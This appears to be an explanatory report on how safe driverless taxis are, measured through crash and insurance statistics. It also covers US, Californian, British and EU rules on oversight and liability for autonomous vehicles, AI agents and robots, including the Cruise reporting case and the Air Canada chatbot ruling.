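Insurance claims are another measure. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, studied 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that there were nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, which were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Because there were only two injury claims, the reduction in injury claims could plausibly be as low as 71%.

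Insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, and they focus on damage that Waymo might have to pay for. But insurers also pay claims for other reasons. Waymo's head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" but a very good one.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27, less than a fifth as high. Waymo assumes people don't report 32% of injury crashes, which raises its benchmark by 47%. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographical. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Dense parts of cities tend to have more crashes.

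Waymo's approach is reasonable, and it publishes the data so that others can check it. The adjustments affect the size of the benefit more than whether it exists. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47% below even Teoh and colleagues' benchmark, which is much lower than Waymo's.

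Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because there is nobody inside to hurt. In Teoh and colleagues' study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The reduction in airbag crashes is similar, which suggests that empty cars don't explain most of the benefit.

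But a passenger might reasonably care about crashes per mile driven with a rider. Nearly 48% of Waymo's miles in California last summer had no rider. If that share applied everywhere, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would rise to about 1.3 per million miles with a rider. That is still about a third of Waymo's human benchmark, although human taxi drivers also drive some miles without passengers.

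An autonomous car that is safer than the average human driver may not be safer than a good one, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA calls this bar "way too low". Comparing Waymo only with good drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The insurance study included one tougher comparison, with human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

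### Why the other companies are hard to compare

Teoh and colleagues calculated a crash rate only for Waymo because it was the only company that published enough mileage data. Zoox's total of a million riders can't be used in place of mileage, since a rider might travel one mile or ten.

Tesla has published a total of about 3.1 million driverless miles and descriptions of 17 crashes. These don't give a useful crash rate because the mileage runs from January to October 2026 and covers only cars with nobody at the wheel, while the crashes go back to 2025 and include cars with a safety monitor on board.

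Even with matching figures, 3.1 million miles would be too few to judge serious injuries. At Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 0.65 serious crashes over that distance, with about a 52% chance of having none.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the share of crashes of each type among automated cars and human drivers. The single-author study uses federal crash reports from every operator. For automated cars with nobody on board to drive, the share of crashes that involved turning across another vehicle's path was 23% to 46% of the share for human drivers. The share that involved only one vehicle was 19% to 56% of the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind.

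A smaller share of left-turn crashes doesn't mean a lower rate of them. A fleet with two left-turn crashes out of 100 has a smaller share than a fleet with one out of ten, but has had more left-turn crashes. The comparison is also mainly about Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes.

Another weakness is that the companies write the crash reports themselves. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes by type. Of 26 crashes where the form showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way, apparently because it relied on the company's account. Jang therefore used the form's standard fields for the rear-end result. The finding about turns depends more on the model, since the form can't fully confirm it.

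### How many miles without a death

Minor crashes happen often enough to measure quickly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles of supervised driving were enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in low-severity collisions. Detecting differences in deaths takes far longer because deaths are so rare.

If a fleet's true death rate is $\lambda$ per mile and deaths happen independently, the chance of none in $N$ miles is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is

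$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a fleet's rate is below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the recent US average, a company needs about 250 million miles without a death. Any death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
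| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |

A fleet with a true death rate 80% below the average would still have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 250 million miles, and so of failing this test.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as six per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet of average human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

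Waymo has since passed 250 million miles, but it says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. It counts deaths together with serious injuries, and the combined count doesn't show how many miles were free of deaths. The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. Against the local figure of 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, about 136 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate.

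### Old software and new roads

These calculations treat all of a fleet's miles as evidence about the same driver. But a software update can change a whole fleet's driving within days, while a person's driving changes gradually. In his paper on insurance pricing, Jang describes each release as a sudden change in the insured risk.

A pooled crash rate reveals little about the latest release. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and an update then doubles the rate. Four weeks and 16 million miles later, the pooled rate has risen only from 0.60 to 0.64. Waymo's actual totals are just as slow to change. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes through March 2026, and the percentage was the same after another 50 million miles.

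Waymo argues that splitting the miles by software release would leave too few crashes in each group, and that researchers have long pooled data from different versions of other safety technology. Both points are fair. Pooled figures can show whether Waymo's programme has reduced crashes so far, but the company needs other tests to decide whether a new release is safe.

A similar problem arises when a service enters a new city. Jang modelled Waymo's crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and calculated how much weight, from 0 to 1, an insurer should give each city's own record, with the rest going to the wider pool. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even an established city's record should count for less than half of the estimate. A city that Waymo has just entered has no record of its own to use.

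Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets and leaves out freeways, because the company hasn't driven enough miles on them. Its low crash rates therefore don't show how safe the cars are on the freeways where they entered closed lanes.

### A school bus that nobody hit

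Waymo's illegal passes of school buses caused no reported collisions, so they add nothing to its crash rate, however dangerous they were. If one illegal pass in 10,000 hit a child, a fleet that made 60 such passes would have a 99.4% chance of hitting nobody, and its crash record would then look the same as if it had stopped every time.

Regulators need to divide illegal passes by the number of stopped school buses the cars met. A fleet that drives mostly at night might have few violations per million miles and still illegally pass half the stopped buses it meets. Waymo would have to supply the number of encounters.

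### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. It was about 8.30 a.m. and the weather was clear. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street with nobody inside. It was going 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

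Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She didn't need an ambulance to take her to hospital. The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause.

This is presumably one of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in the table of Waymo's statistics. The company also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl harder. Nobody can observe what a different driver would have done, so the claim has to come from a model. For comparisons like this, Waymo uses a simulated driver called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, who sometimes looks at a phone.

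The result depends on when the child became visible, how soon the driver braked, and how fast the car was already going. Suppose she came into view 5 metres ahead and the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared:

| Speed when she appears | Delay before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 0.3 seconds | 8 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.5 seconds | 14 mph |
| 17 mph | 0.7 seconds | 17 mph |
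| 12 mph | 0.7 seconds | 7 mph |

These figures are illustrative and do not reconstruct the crash. The first three rows make Waymo's claim plausible, since software can react sooner than a person and a few tenths of a second make a large difference. The last row represents a careful driver who might already have slowed to 12 mph after seeing children get out of queuing cars. That driver would have hit the girl at a lower speed despite reacting later. If Waymo's model starts the human driver at the same 17 mph as the car, the claim could miss this difference, because the model compares reactions but not decisions about how fast to drive past a school. Many human drivers would have been going faster than 17 mph. The NTSB has video from the school and the car, which may show when the girl first became visible and whether there was reason to slow down sooner.

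### A good average with a recurring fault

A fleet can have a low average crash rate despite a serious, recurring defect, because the defect may affect very few miles. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in 40 days in autumn 2026. At four million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 23 million miles in that time. If each of the 11 incidents had injured someone, they would have added about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 1.15, still less than a third of its human benchmark, so the low average would have been a poor guide to the danger road workers faced.

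## Who is responsible when oversight is shared

If one of those cars had hit a road worker, people could have blamed the software's developer, the company running the fleet, or a remote assistant who had told the car to go ahead. Being responsible can mean having to prevent the harm, report it, or pay for it, or being able to order the system to stop. Often no single person or company has all four responsibilities.

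For a driverless taxi in California, the division is roughly this:

| | Prevent harm | Report it | Pay for it | Order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Certifies the vehicle and makes the case that it is safe | Crashes, system failures and stuck cars | Must show it can pay court judgments | Can ground every car |
| Fleet operator | Chooses where and when the cars run | Usually the same company as the developer | Usually the same company as the developer | Can take its own cars off the road |
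| Remote worker | Gives correct answers and follows first responders' instructions | Tells the employer | The employer normally pays | Can immobilise a car |
| Passenger | Takes ordinary care | No duty | Normally nothing | Can ask their own car to stop |

Waymo is both developer and operator, which makes responsibility fairly simple to assign. The roles separate when Uber sends a customer a Zoox, or when Tesla sells a Cybercab to someone who will own it but can't drive it.

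### Zoox's exemption and Tesla's certificate

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and windows. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can check the certification afterwards.

Many of these standards assume that a person is driving. Zoox's vehicle has no brake pedal or mirrors, so the company asked for an exemption. NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Tesla's Cybercab has no pedals or mirrors either, but Tesla certified that it meets every applicable standard.

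The two routes give NHTSA very different amounts of control. Carrier Management (2026) describes the conditions on Zoox:

| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vehicles | Up to 2,500 a year for two years | No limit under self-certification |
| Sale to the public | Forbidden | Tesla has invited selected customers to buy |
| Remote operators | Must be in the United States | No such condition |
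| Reporting | Extra reports on crashes and inappropriate stops, plus public maps of where the vehicles run | The usual federal crash reports |
| NHTSA's special power | Can withdraw the exemption | None, because there is no exemption to withdraw |

On 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab entered service, NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply. Tesla might argue, for example, that a rule about what the driver can see in a mirror is meaningless in a car without a driver. NHTSA could reply that Zoox's vehicle had no mirrors either and needed an exemption. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, thinks the audit shows NHTSA is "super frustrated" with Tesla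 for avoiding the exemption process, according to Bode (2026), in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*.

Neither route tests how well the software drives. In its Zoox decision, NHTSA wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that it had no authority to demand better driving when deciding on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Aurora, who expected the decision to help Tesla certify its own cars. It does help with questions about Tesla's camera-only software, but the audit is about whether the equipment standards apply.

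A company can comply with every federal equipment standard and still release a car that drives past stopped school buses. NHTSA can then treat the fault as a safety defect, as it did with Waymo, but by then the cars are already on the road. Cathy Chase, who runs a road safety campaign group, told Axios that there is no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles are safe. Her claim is too strong for Waymo, which has a long and mostly good safety record, but it is fair for Zoox and Tesla, which haven't published enough data for anyone to calculate a comparable crash rate.

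NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. A three-year project that began in summer 2026 would finish about six months after that.

### What Cruise left out

Once the cars are in service, regulators depend heavily on companies to report what goes wrong. A standing NHTSA order requires them to report crashes, and they reported 927 in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Recalls and independent safety studies draw on these reports, so an incomplete report can mislead many people besides the official who first reads it.

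After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles took away the company's permit. The California State Assembly links the decision to claims that Cruise had shown a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also left out the dragging.

A human driver had hit the woman first and fled, so leaving out the dragging made the crash look like bad luck for a robotaxi that had braked. The dragging revealed a fault in how the software responded after a collision, and every Cruise car with that software could have done the same.

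In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1 million in total: $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. That was a small amount for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permit did much more damage. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver in California, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxi service.

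### California's new powers

Two months before that crash, Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles and freezing at junctions. The DMV could suspend or revoke the company's permit but couldn't impose anything milder, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

Under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, road types, hours or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. It imposed this kind of restriction in November, when it changed Waymo's permit to ban its cars from freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) points out that the DMV's authority ends at the state line. Road workers in Phoenix had to rely on Waymo to pause there voluntarily.

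Local emergency officials can also electronically order a company to clear an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes.

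California police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notices began on 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Assembly's paper gives the date as 1 January, but the DMV had not yet adopted the rules then. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration documents. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

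The system has two obvious weaknesses. The rules set no penalty for a notice, whereas a human driver faces a fine and can eventually lose their licence. Police also don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may learn of a violation only from the company that committed it. That seems an odd risk to take after Cruise, since sending a second copy would take almost no effort.

Companies must also report each "immobilization", a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it away. Fewer than 64 of the 1,593 long stops Waymo's cars made on the day of the blackout would have counted, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves after nearly all of them. The Public Utilities Commission has separate reporting rules for robotaxi services, which may cover some of the other stops.

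A company must complete at least 100,000 test miles in an ordinary-sized vehicle before it can offer driverless rides. By the rule of three, driving that far without an injury crash would show only that the rate was probably below 30 per million miles, about eight times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The mileage requirement can therefore catch only very unsafe systems. More depends on the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle and its software are safe. Companies must cover at least 14 areas in it. The DMV evaluates the contents and can refuse a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules don't define.

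### Paying for a car nobody drove

Someone hurt by a careless driver usually claims against that driver and their insurer. If the vehicle had no driver, the injured person may have to prove that the software had a defect, which requires logs and experts that few people can afford.

Ohio's House Bill 1034 would make owners of driverless cars responsible for their cars' traffic violations and require ride companies to carry $1 million of insurance, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*. The bill was in committee in December 2026. Mike Maillis, a lawyer whose firm could represent accident victims, says injured people might still have to prove a design flaw. He wants owners or manufacturers to be automatically liable for injuries and ride companies to carry more insurance.

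The rule on violations works well for Waymo, which owns its cars and can change how they drive. But a private Cybercab owner would be responsible for an illegal turn despite having no steering wheel to prevent it. The owner could stop using the car, but only Tesla could correct the software, so fining Tesla would be more likely to get the problem fixed.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to giving responsibility to those with the power to act on it. Each self-driving car must have an authorised company responsible for how it behaves, and must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If a car needs nobody at the controls, a licensed operator also has duties. These companies can commit a crime by withholding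 safety information from the authorities or giving them false information.

Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The insurer and the manufacturer may still have to argue over whether the software was defective, but the injured person doesn't have to take part. The British approach still needs testing in practice, because much of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

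### What Congress has and hasn't passed

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 is the main American bill on driverless cars. It would set safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on 10 February. In June, FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) still listed that vote as the last action, and the full committee had yet to reach agreement.

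A bill on driverless lorries has had much broader support. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport bill that a House committee approved by 62 votes to 2 in May. Despite the article's title, the full House had not voted. Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that a driverless lorry is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A person would have to be on board if the vehicle carried hazardous materials or mainly children.

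The bill also has some of the most detailed proposals on remote staff. Remote drivers would need to be qualified, licensed and in the United States. Time spent monitoring a lorry would count as driving time, which federal rules limit to 11 hours in a 14-hour working day. If this applied to Aurora's remote assistants, who work 12-hour shifts, the company might have to shorten the shifts or keep at least an hour of each free of monitoring. A committee of companies, unions, police and others would consider how many lorries one person can safely look after.

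For cars, Senator Markey's office (2026) promised a bill in March on where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need, how much signal delay is allowed and what companies must report. California already requires remote staff to hold a valid driving licence, but the DMV accepts foreign licences. An assistant in the Philippines could therefore lawfully help a Waymo in San Francisco but not a Zoox.

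By November there were still no clear national safety rules, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* More than half the states had their own laws.

### National rules or local ones

Companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Tesla and Honda both support the SELF DRIVE Act for this reason, Briceno reports. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says the current "patchwork" stifles innovation. The argument is especially strong for freight. A lorry going from Dallas to Los Angeles crosses four states, and requiring a different warning light or crash form in each doesn't make anyone safer. California has avoided one such problem by using the federal format for crash reports. It will keep requiring the reports even if the federal government stops.

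Some of California's other requirements are harder to reconcile with a national system. Covington notes that federal law may override the state's rules on vehicle design, such as the required light that shows when the automated system is engaged. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that the bill could override at least some state and local rules on driverless lorries.

Supporters of local powers have concerns that a vehicle safety standard wouldn't address. In Washington, DC, a council bill would allow robotaxis by 2028 but cap them at 800 across all companies, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. Its sponsor, Charles Allen, wants to avoid repeating what happened when Uber and Lyft arrived before there were any rules, citing congestion and drivers who avoided certain neighbourhoods. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California last summer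 had no rider aboard, so a city has good reason to care how many cars are circulating, however well they drive. But if robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, a cap would limit that benefit. Taxi drivers may also support a low cap because they want less competition.

Local officials can also act on problems they notice first. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, eight days before the company filed its federal recall. But a city can't judge a fleet's software from a few incidents on its streets, and it may not be able to make a company share its logs. Companies have refused to tell even a senator how often remote staff intervene. A national disclosure rule would give cities better evidence to act on.

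If Congress overrode state safety rules now, it would remove California's safety case requirement and its power to restrict fleets before NHTSA had any standard for driving software. Writing the national standard first and leaving states their current powers until it takes effect would be safer. Even then, cities would still need to close streets and clear emergency scenes, because no federal agency can do that within two minutes.

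### An airline's chatbot and a traveller's agent

For travel, the best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount later. The airline's policy, which was on another page of the site, didn't allow this. Air Canada refused to pay.

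Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning would fit most companies that offer their customers a chatbot.

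Moffatt's argument doesn't transfer so easily to an agent that works for the traveller. Suppose an airline states its refund policy correctly, but the traveller's booking agent misreads it and buys a non-refundable ticket. The airline has misled nobody, so the argument gives the traveller no claim against it. The agent's developer is a more natural target, since it supplied the software and can correct it. But the traveller may have accepted terms that limit the developer's liability, and an airline's promise about its own fares is different from a third party's attempt to interpret them.

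A confirmation step makes the dispute harder to settle. If the traveller asked for Thursday, the agent chose Tuesday, and the traveller pressed "approve", the developer could say that the traveller had the last chance to prevent the mistake. That defence is reasonable if the screen showed the date clearly and asked about little else, but much weaker if this was the nineteenth approval request in ten minutes. A record of the original instruction and of exactly what the traveller saw would help, and the developer is best placed to keep it.

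### Stop controls in warehouses and homes

European law gives a company that makes robots different duties from one that uses AI to manage people. The EU's Machinery Regulation, written to apply from January 2027, covers the physical machine. Makers of autonomous mobile machinery, such as a robot that carries shelves, must let a supervisor receive information from it remotely and stop it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor can then order a stop, but a warehouse still needs someone at the controls who is paying attention.

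Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which can include software that assigns warehouse work based on how individual employees behave. The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The employer must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. EU lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026, so employees can't yet rely on them.

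The division is less helpful in a home. The Act's duties for organisations that use AI don't apply to someone using it for a purely personal purpose, so a family wouldn't have to appoint a trained overseer for its robot. That is sensible, because few parents could oversee a robot while doing housework. The maker therefore has more to do, especially a company like 1X, which builds the robot, employs the person who controls it remotely and decides what happens to the video.
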